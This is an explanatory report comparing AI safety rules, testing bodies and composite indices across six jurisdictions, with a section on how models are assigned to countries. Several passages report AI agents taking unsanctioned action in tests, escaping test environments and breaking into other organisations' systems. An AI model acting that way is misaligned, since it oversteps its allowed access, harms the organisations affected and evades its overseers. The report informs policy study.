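# Comparing countries on AI safety and regulation, and deciding which country an AI model belongs to

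## What is compared, and why a model's country matters

Governments, universities and research institutes compare countries on AI safety, meaning how well each guards against serious harm from artificial intelligence. The harm may come from people who misuse a system, from a system that malfunctions, or from one that its operators can no longer correct or shut down. These comparisons inform new laws, public purchasing and trade policy. They differ in what they measure, and many depend on first deciding which country an AI model comes from.

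### Rules, developers and models

A country's "approach to AI safety" may refer to the statutes, regulations and official guidance in force there. It may also refer to what the developers based there do, such as whether they test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and publish the results, or to how those developers' models behave in tests, such as whether a model gives a user instructions for making a weapon. Evidence of the rules comes from official gazettes, evidence of developers' practices comes mostly from documents that the companies write themselves, and evidence of a model's behaviour comes only from running the model.

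The European Union and the United States show that a place's AI rules can be much more or less developed than its AI industry. The EU has a binding statute, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act requires companies that market models with "systemic risks", meaning risks that could significantly affect the whole EU market, to evaluate those models, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Yet *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classes the EU among the "AI middle powers", places that carry weight as markets or rule-makers but host no developer at the frontier of capability. The paper sets the threshold for the frontier at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model. By outside estimates, no developer headquartered in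 the EU, including France's Mistral AI, had reached that threshold by 30 July 2026.

The United States is nearly the reverse. Most of the world's most capable models come from there or from China, but the country has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. Much of what binds companies comes from state law and federal agencies' existing powers. Ranking the EU and the United States by statute would put the EU first, but nearly all the material on frontier developers' precautions would come from the United States.

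Neither analyst would learn how the models behave. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, which nobody could have learned from reading statutes.

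Even a comparison limited to rules can give odd results. Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), ranks the United States first in the G20 group of large economies, with 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, and China near the bottom, with one. But Prabhakar and colleagues describe several Chinese instruments that impose duties on AI companies, including 2022 provisions on synthetic media, 2023 measures on generative AI and labelling requirements that took effect in 2025. The count presumably omits these because regulators issued them and the legislature did not pass them as bills. Stanford HAI cautions that the number of laws doesn't measure their significance, since one major law can outweigh dozens of narrow ones.

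### The basic terms

A jurisdiction is a territory with its own law-making power: a country, a US state, or the European Union. The word is more exact than "country", but jurisdictions can overlap. The twenty jurisdictions of Schwab and colleagues include France, Germany and the EU, whose AI Act applies in both countries. US states overlap with the federal jurisdiction in the same way. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Whether it also counts as part of the American approach depends on the scope that an analyst has declared. Prabhakar and colleagues would either leave state law out of the federal assessment or assess it separately.

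The developer of a model is the organisation that trained it or directed its training. "Provider" is a legal term in the AI Act, whose definitions are reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. For example, a supermarket chain that commissioned a model and released it in the EU under its own brand would be the provider, even if another company did all the training.

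General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, but the cutoff is a matter of choice. Schwab and colleagues used California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. A comparison that used the lower European figure might find frontier developers in more places.

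Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer discloses its data or code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer cannot recall weights once they are out, and users can remove safeguards more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one. Open weights also complicate comparisons between countries, because a developer in one country can take a model from another and train it further.

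Courts or regulators can enforce binding rules, but not voluntary guidance or pledges, however detailed. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the provisions in their sample were in binding law. Of the twenty jurisdictions, sixteen addressed at least three of the four areas they examined (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only the EU had a binding rule requiring model developers to evaluate their models. Counting the topics covered would therefore make the jurisdictions look much more alike than they are.

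Some instruments fall between the two categories. Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, is a statute, and the government can request information under it and disclose noncompliance, but it contains no fines or criminal penalties for private companies. The accord that the leaders of six American technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is more clearly a pledge. The law firm Arnold & Porter classes it as voluntary in *What’s In A Name?* (2026). The companies have since promised to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

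Rules also differ in breadth. Horizontal rules, such as the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act (in effect since January 2026), cover AI across the economy. Sectoral rules apply to one field, such as finance or health. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and relies on existing regulators, each of which interprets five common principles within its own remit. Someone who looked only for a national AI law could wrongly conclude that AI is unregulated there.

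An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced models or studies their risks, whatever its official name. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart was first the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change followed a September 2026 executive order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter explain that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. The international network of these institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU,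 France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

Membership also reveals little about capacity. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. A comparison that awarded one point for having an institute would score the two countries equally.

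A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. At least twelve companies had one by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A framework is evidence of what a developer intends to do. It can also be partly a matter of law, since companies subject to California's statute must disclose their safety protocols.

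### Why a model needs a country

A law belongs to the country whose legislature passed it, as the AI Basic Act belongs to South Korea. Safety frameworks and test scores aren't tied to a country in this way, so anyone who claims that one country's developers publish more about their testing, or that its models refuse more dangerous requests, first needs a list of that country's developers and models.

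Simple counts also depend on how models are assigned to countries. Stanford HAI reports that by the end of 2025 developers had released 1,618 AI models in the United States, 849 in China and 666 in Europe and Central Asia. The figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks published models, and each required hundreds of separate decisions about where a model belongs. The rule for making these decisions, called an attribution rule, may use the developer's headquarters, its place of incorporation or the affiliations of the people who wrote the technical paper, and these do not always agree.

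Governments also have to decide which country a model belongs to. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes evaluating "U.S. and adversary" systems, assessing the adoption of foreign ones, and looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems. To do this, the centre's staff must first decide which models are foreign. They described Z.ai, the developer of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 (June 2026), as "PRC-based", which classifies the model by its developer's location.

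Z.ai is an easy case. Suppose instead that a company called Tern is registered in Singapore, but its managers and engineers work in Toronto. Tern downloads a Chinese developer's open-weight model, trains it further on its own data, names the result Heron and sells it to businesses in Germany.

An analyst who goes by incorporation adds Heron to Singapore's total, while one who goes by headquarters adds it to Canada's. A security official worried about backdoors may care little about either and treat the model as Chinese, since the weights originated in China. No common rule makes Heron a German model, but European law may well apply to it. The European Commission explains that the AI Act covers providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are established. It is a further legal question whether Tern would count as the provider of a new model or only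 as a company building a product on somebody else's.

The choice of country can change a finding. Suppose testers put 100 dangerous requests to each of several models, and Heron complies with 40 of them. Four Canadian models comply with 10 each, and four Chinese models with 30 each. Counting Heron as Canadian raises the Canadian average from 10 to 16, which leaves a gap of 14 points between the two countries. Counting it as Chinese raises the Chinese average from 30 to 32, which leaves a gap of 22 points, although the models' behavior is the same. The scores also don't show who is responsible for Heron's result. The Chinese developer may have released a model with weak safeguards, or Tern's further training may have damaged good ones.

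### Who uses the comparisons

Legislators use comparisons of rules to see what other jurisdictions require and where their own law has gaps. Schwab and colleagues built their dataset partly to help policymakers find provisions on which different regimes might align. A model's country is mostly secondary for legislators, but they need to know whether their law can reach any frontier developer, because a government has far less power over a company it can neither license nor tax.

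Procurement offices have to decide about particular products. According to NIST, the American centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much federal purchasing, to help evaluate AI at the point of purchase. A company's origin also matters in trade promotion. MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption* describes a Commerce Department office in San Francisco that opened to help export "American AI" and now also introduces American AI companies to federal agencies. Its officials need some working idea of what makes a company American, and it would not be obvious whether a firm like Tern qualifies.

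Export-control officials decide which technology may leave the country and who may receive it. Their decisions have mostly concerned advanced chips, but they can also affect model developers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, an American developer, after a dispute that involved the Pentagon, according to *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026), which cites the news agency UPI.

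Researchers use country labels to follow trends, such as the gap between American and Chinese models. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. Those assessments measure capability, not safety. Researchers can calculate a result under two attribution rules and publish both, whereas a purchasing officer has to either accept or reject the product.

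### The steps of a comparison

A comparison of countries' rules, developers and models begins with the law. The analyst asks the same questions about each jurisdiction and may leave the answers in a table or combine them into a composite index, a single score made from many indicators. Evidence about developers' practices comes next, followed by test results for their models. Both kinds of evidence require a rule for attributing developers and models to countries, a policy for cases where information about the developer or the release is missing, and a way of treating models that one country's developer has built on another's. The analyst then has to check the attribution rule against the definitions that laws and procurement offices use for their own purposes, before deciding which conclusions about countries the evidence can support.

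## Six jurisdictions compared on the same questions

The European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan all have official AI policies, but the policies require different things of companies. This section compares them on five questions: which models or services the rules cover, what a company must do before release, what it must disclose, which incidents it must report, and who can enforce the rules and with what penalties.

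The table is current as of December 2026. It covers rules aimed at AI and leaves out most general law, except in the UK, where regulators rely mainly on it. California represents the American states because its frontier AI statute is already in force.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers duties | Before release | Disclosure | Incident reports | Enforcer and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | General-purpose models; further duties for models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Evaluation and mitigation of systemic risks by the provider; no official approval | Technical documentation; public summary of training content; labels on AI output | Serious incidents involving systemic-risk models, "without undue delay" | European Commission; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
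| United States (federal) | No general trigger | Voluntary testing only | No general duty | No general duty | Existing agencies under existing law |
| California | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Publication of a safety framework and a report on the model; no official approval | The same two documents | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Attorney general; $1 million per violation |
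| China | Generative AI services offered to the public | Security assessment and filing for services able to influence public opinion | Filing number; labels on AI output | Illegal content; cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators; suspension of the service, fines under other laws |
| United Kingdom | Depends on the sector and product | No general AI duty; some products need approval | Depends on the sector | Personal data breaches within 72 hours; sectoral duties | Sectoral regulators; up to 10% of worldwide revenue under online safety law |
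| South Korea | High-impact uses, generative AI, and the most advanced models above 10²⁶ operations | Risk assessment and mitigation for the most advanced models | Notice to users; labels on AI output | No separate reporting deadline in the AI Basic Act | Science ministry; 30 million won, with a grace period until at least January 2027 |
| Japan | No specific trigger; a general duty to cooperate with government policy | No general AI duty | Information at the government's request | No general AI duty | Government advice and publicity; no fines |

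### European Union

The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a Commission release from August 2025 carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, defines them as models trained with more than 10²³ operations that can generate language. Providers must document the model for regulators and companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

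Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. According to the text on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

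Providers don't need official permission to release a model. They evaluate it themselves and can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories agree to give a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time they release the model. They also accept fixed deadlines for a first incident report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The Commission has since published a standard form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

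The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3 percent ceiling on fines exceeds the €15 million ceiling when turnover is above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can also fine a provider that withholds documents or refuses access to the model. Procedural rules adopted on 20 July let the Commission test models through APIs, which are interfaces that let one program query another, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

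The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It then sent more pointed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still did not know how many incidents had occurred or which had affected Europe.

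No fine has followed so far. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the information requests. The case may depend on the Act's exemptions for research, since the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

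AI systems follow a later timetable. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly. A recruitment tool that a company sells to private employers in November 2027 and never redesigns could therefore remain exempt.

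Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also prohibited companies from marketing AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports a maximum fine of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the general-purpose rules. Other transparency duties, including telling users that they are talking to a machine, have applied since August.

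The AI Act requires companies to get approval from a national authority before testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat the trial as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval.

### United States

In December 2026, states were still filling the gap left by Congress, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The federal rules that bind AI companies are mostly general or narrow. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company for deceptive claims about a chatbot, as it can for any other product. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 covers intimate images published without consent and, as Stanford HAI notes, explicitly includes deepfakes.

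Much of the rest is executive policy. Prabhakar and colleagues count more than 90 actions in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, on subjects from infrastructure to government adoption. The plan is not a statute, and neither it nor the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 creates a general duty to test models.

California imposes binding duties on developers of frontier models. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident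 involving certain dangerous capabilities. The companies must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

The statute defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if the model uses it against its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a company's server and caused modest financial damage might meet neither condition.

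New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Other states have taken different approaches. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite industry opposition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version based on notices to the people affected. A Utah bill would have required developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically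 opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The administration has spent a year trying to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national standard, and in July the FTC sought comment on a statement that would treat some state laws as pre-empted. None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law this way. The courts have not settled the question, and Colorado rewrote its act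 before any court ruled on the lawsuits against it.

Congress could override state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since proposed a federal minimum that would let states keep stricter laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the other sponsor, a Republican, had not endorsed the changes, and that Trahan might proceed without him. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the prospects of her version. Until Congress acts or a court intervenes, California's duties remain enforceable.

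### China

China requires the most direct official involvement before release, but only for services offered to the public, whatever the model's computing power. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover these services in mainland China. They do not cover a laboratory that trains a model and uses it only internally.

A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, officials review the application before the service launches and may ask for changes, so filing works much like licensing. The regulator reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

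The tests mainly concern the service's outputs. The technical standard issued in February 2024 to guide these assessments lists 31 risks under five headings, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a sample that it ought to answer, so a model that refused every political question would fail.

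Providers that discover illegal content must also stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Separate cybersecurity rules set short deadlines for reporting serious network incidents. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated content and identifying information in the file's metadata.

Rules on human-like interaction, in force since July 2026, extend this oversight to services that simulate a companion or a personality. The regulator's December 2025 draft addressed emotional dependence, for example by proposing that providers remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

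Chinese regulators can order corrections or suspend a service, and can impose fines under the country's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. For a company with one main product, suspension may matter more than a fine.

### United Kingdom

In the UK, the rules and the regulator depend on the product. Software that helps doctors diagnose patients may need approval as a medical device before sale, while the financial regulator oversees banks that use AI to assess borrowers. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law when a model involves personal data, and can fine companies up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Companies must notify it of most personal data breaches within 72 hours.

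Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine online services up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for breaching the Online Safety Act. It opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom could do this without an AI statute, and the percentage cap on its fines is more than three times the AI Act's cap for providers of general-purpose AI models.

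The sectoral approach does not, however, cover risks that come from a model itself rather than from its use in a particular sector. No UK statute requires a developer to test whether a general-purpose model can help someone make a biological weapon, or to tell the government if it can. The UK relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily with AISI on both.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and combines support for the industry with three groups of duties. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it in advance and label the output. Companies that offer AI for high-impact uses, such as medical care, hiring and loan decisions, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep documentation. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate risks over the model's life and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety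 incidents. This third group of duties covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that also meet criteria in the implementing decree.

These developers report the results of their safety measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This differs from a duty to report each incident by a deadline, so someone who coded "incident reporting" as present or absent could defend either answer.

The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order a company to correct it. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. Even after the grace period, the fine would be trivial for a large developer, but an order to stop or correct a violation could cost it far more.

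### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act mostly aims to promote AI. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to adopt a national AI plan. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance to the companies involved. The government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business set out more detailed expectations on testing, transparency and security.

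In an early indication of how this works, the Japanese government responded to the Grok images in January 2026 by asking X to improve its safeguards, whereas Ofcom opened an investigation that could end in a fine. A Japanese request may still be effective if a company values its relations with the government, but an outsider can't tell from the statute whether it will be. Other Japanese laws, including those on privacy, copyright and defamation, still apply to AI.

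### State testing bodies

Five of the six jurisdictions belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, but the bodies that represent them have quite different powers. The members compare methods and have run joint tests, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents in several languages. The network has no power to obtain a model or stop a release.

The EU's member is the AI Office, which is also a regulator. It can use the Commission's legal power to demand access to a model, but this does not amount to a system for inspecting models before release. A Scientific Panel of sixty independent experts advises the Office. The Office receives confidential complaints from whistleblowers, and the European Commission runs a separate channel for companies that build on somebody else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules.

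The UK's AISI has no such legal power and depends on developers to give it models, which several have done before release. It has a much larger budget than its American counterpart and publishes findings on cyber and biological capabilities, safeguards and the behaviour of agents. Developers can withdraw their cooperation, and AISI can't block a release if it finds something alarming.

The American centre, CAISI, also relies on agreements with developers to test their models. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that provided for access to major models before and after release. It needs no agreement to test Chinese open-weight models, because it can download them. The public may therefore learn more from the centre about foreign models than American ones, particularly now that it has stopped publishing its research.

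South Korea and Japan have placed their AI safety institutes inside existing public bodies, and neither institute licenses models. South Korea's opened in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and the AI Basic Act gives it a legal basis. Japan's opened in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency and has published guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

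China is outside the network. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and research institutes, and presents itself as the counterpart to foreign safety institutes, but it has little formal authority. The Cyberspace Administration runs the filing system and decides whether a chatbot may launch, so an analyst looking for China's "AI safety institute" could miss the regulator.

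### What "strict" and "light" hide

China looks stricter than the UK on whether a company needs official clearance before it launches a chatbot. It is less clear which country is stricter on whether anyone outside the company checks the model for dangerous capabilities. China's filing tests concentrate on content, so a model could pass them and still give expert help with a cyberattack that the test questions didn't cover. In the UK, AISI's specialists may spend weeks testing a model for that kind of help, but the developer can refuse them access or release the model whatever they find.

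China addresses dangerous capabilities in its AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, which discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. But the framework is guidance, and both countries rely largely on voluntary measures for these risks, despite their different reputations.

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so its provider would normally have to evaluate it and report serious incidents. It is below the thresholds in California and South Korea, so their frontier duties would not apply. In China, the provider would have to file if it offered the model to the public as a chatbot, whatever the model's size. The EU is the strictest of the four on mid-sized models used only by businesses, although California and South Korea may require similar work for larger ones.

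Maximum fines can mislead in the same way, because they don't show how likely a regulator is to impose a fine. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million under the AI Act's general-purpose rules, $1 million per violation in California and about $20,000 in South Korea. By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined any provider of general-purpose models under the AI Act's rules, though it had been able to do so for only four months.

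Many summaries of AI law mention "incident reporting", but whether the agent escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic required a report depends heavily on each jurisdiction's definitions. The Commission received incident reports and could demand more information. California's statute might not have required a report if nobody was hurt and the agents' conduct did not meet its test for deception. In the UK, a duty to report could have arisen if the agents had exposed personal data, and it might have fallen on the organisation they broke into. Japan's AI Promotion Act would not have required a report.

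## Building country indices and rankings

The table of six jurisdictions leaves readers to decide whether California's deadline for reporting incidents matters more than China's filing system. A composite index builds such judgments into one score or rank for each country, which is easy to quote but doesn't by itself show what the judgments were.

### From evidence to a score

Index builders first choose indicators, and the names they give to groups of indicators can mislead. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) lists the contents of nine AI indices and similar reports. In Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, "Responsible AI" means the number of papers on the subject submitted to six academic conferences, so a country with many researchers can score well regardless of its laws. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index has a "Regulation and Ethics"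 dimension, which covers government effectiveness and how well the law adapts to digital business models. Neither measures whether anyone in the country tests models for dangerous capabilities.

The builders then collect evidence and turn it into numbers. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, for example, asks twelve questions about each country and gives 1 point for "yes", 0.5 for "partly" and 0 for "no".

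Other indicators come in different units, such as dollars or numbers of laws, and builders have to put them on a common scale. In min-max normalisation, the lowest country in the sample gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's raw value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values in the sample. Suppose country A has published 3 evaluations of AI models and country B has published 8, in a sample that runs from 0 to 10. They score 0.3 and 0.8. If a country with 20 evaluations joins the sample, A's score falls to 0.15 and B's to 0.4, although neither has published fewer evaluations.

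Finally, the builders choose weights (w) that add up to 1, and combine the scores. Most use the weighted arithmetic mean:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose A scores 0.9 on law and 0.3 on testing, while B scores 0.5 on law and 0.8 on testing. With equal weights, B leads by 0.65 to 0.60. With a weight of 0.7 on law, A leads by 0.72 to 0.59. The two countries tie when law has a weight of about 0.56, so a builder who considers law only slightly more important than testing could put A first. Adding the new country to the sample would also put A first, even with equal weights, because the testing scores would fall to 0.15 for A and 0.4 for B, giving A a lead of 0.525 to 0.45.

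In an arithmetic mean, a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another. The weighted geometric mean allows less of this:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

With a weight of 0.6 on law, the arithmetic mean puts country A ahead of country B by 0.66 to 0.62, but the geometric mean puts B ahead by 0.60 to 0.58. A zero on any indicator also makes the geometric score zero. That suits an index builder who thinks no amount of legislation can replace testing, but it is harsh if the zero only means that nobody found the evidence.

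Equal weighting can still favor some indicators, because each indicator's share of the score depends on how the builder groups them. According to Puerta Pereira, the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, gave equal weight to its three pillars, to the dimensions within each pillar, and to the indicators within each dimension. One of the four dimensions in the government pillar had a single indicator, whether the country had a national AI strategy, so that indicator made up a twelfth of the total score. Data protection law shared its dimension with four other indicators, so it made up only a sixtieth.

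Equal weights are at least simple to check, and nobody has good evidence on how much a law contributes to safety compared with a testing programme. Stanford addresses this by letting users adjust the weights in its tool.

### What the main indices measure

The Global Index on Responsible AI measures how far countries protect human rights as AI spreads. Its second edition was released in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a press release from the Global Center on AI Governance, describes how the index's builders turned international commitments, such as the OECD AI Principles, into indicators and hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect the evidence. Norway came first with 74.66 out of 100, followed by Italy and Ireland. The United States scored 53.34 and China 43.58,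 against a global average of about 35.

"Trust and Safety" is one of the index's five dimensions, and the builders take a broad view of safety. They argue that governments concentrate on technical safeguards and neglect harm to people. They found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries, and frameworks on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence in only 49. Where a framework was active, they found evidence that the government was carrying it out in 55 percent of cases.

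*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2025), produced by a group of research institutes in Beijing, is based on the principle that a country's governance should match its level of AI development. Its total score therefore includes research, infrastructure and industry, alongside laws, recorded AI incidents and public attitudes. China came first and the United States second, the reverse of their order a year earlier. The team attributes the US drop mainly to the repeal of Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's order on safe and trustworthy AI. A companion project, the Global Index for AI Safety, also covers 40 countries but measures only safety.

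Oxford Insights' 2025 index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) has the widest coverage, with 195 countries. It assesses to what extent a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". Its "Resilience" pillar combines safety with the social, economic and environmental effects of AI. The United States came first overall, but only ninth on Resilience and 27th on Governance. Its lead comes largely from two other pillars, AI infrastructure and the development and spread of the technology, on which China came second. A high overall rank therefore doesn't show that a country does well on safety.

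| Index | Countries | Indicators | Period or date | Highest-ranked | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI, second edition | 135 | Five dimensions, more than 68,000 data points | November 2023 to September 2025 | Norway, Italy, Ireland | One of five dimensions, defined broadly |
| AGILE Index 2025 | 40 | 43 | Mostly data up to 2024 | China, United States | Mixed with AI development and governance |
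| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | 195 | 69 | Corrected edition of January 2026 | United States, France, United Kingdom | Part of one of six pillars |

Index builders also disagree about how to treat voluntary guidance. Iida and colleagues accept both law and guidance as ways to reach similar goals. The Global Center on AI Governance records whether each framework is binding, and found that 78 percent of cases in the Global South were non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North.

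Rankings can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the countries. Oxford Insights first published its 2025 results in December with incorrect scores. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) used that version, which ranked China sixth, South Korea eighth and the Philippines 49th. In the corrected version they are eighth, fifth and 43rd. China was 23rd in 2024, but Oxford Insights changed the index's central question and indicators between the two editions, so the jump to eighth doesn't measure how much Chinese policy improved.

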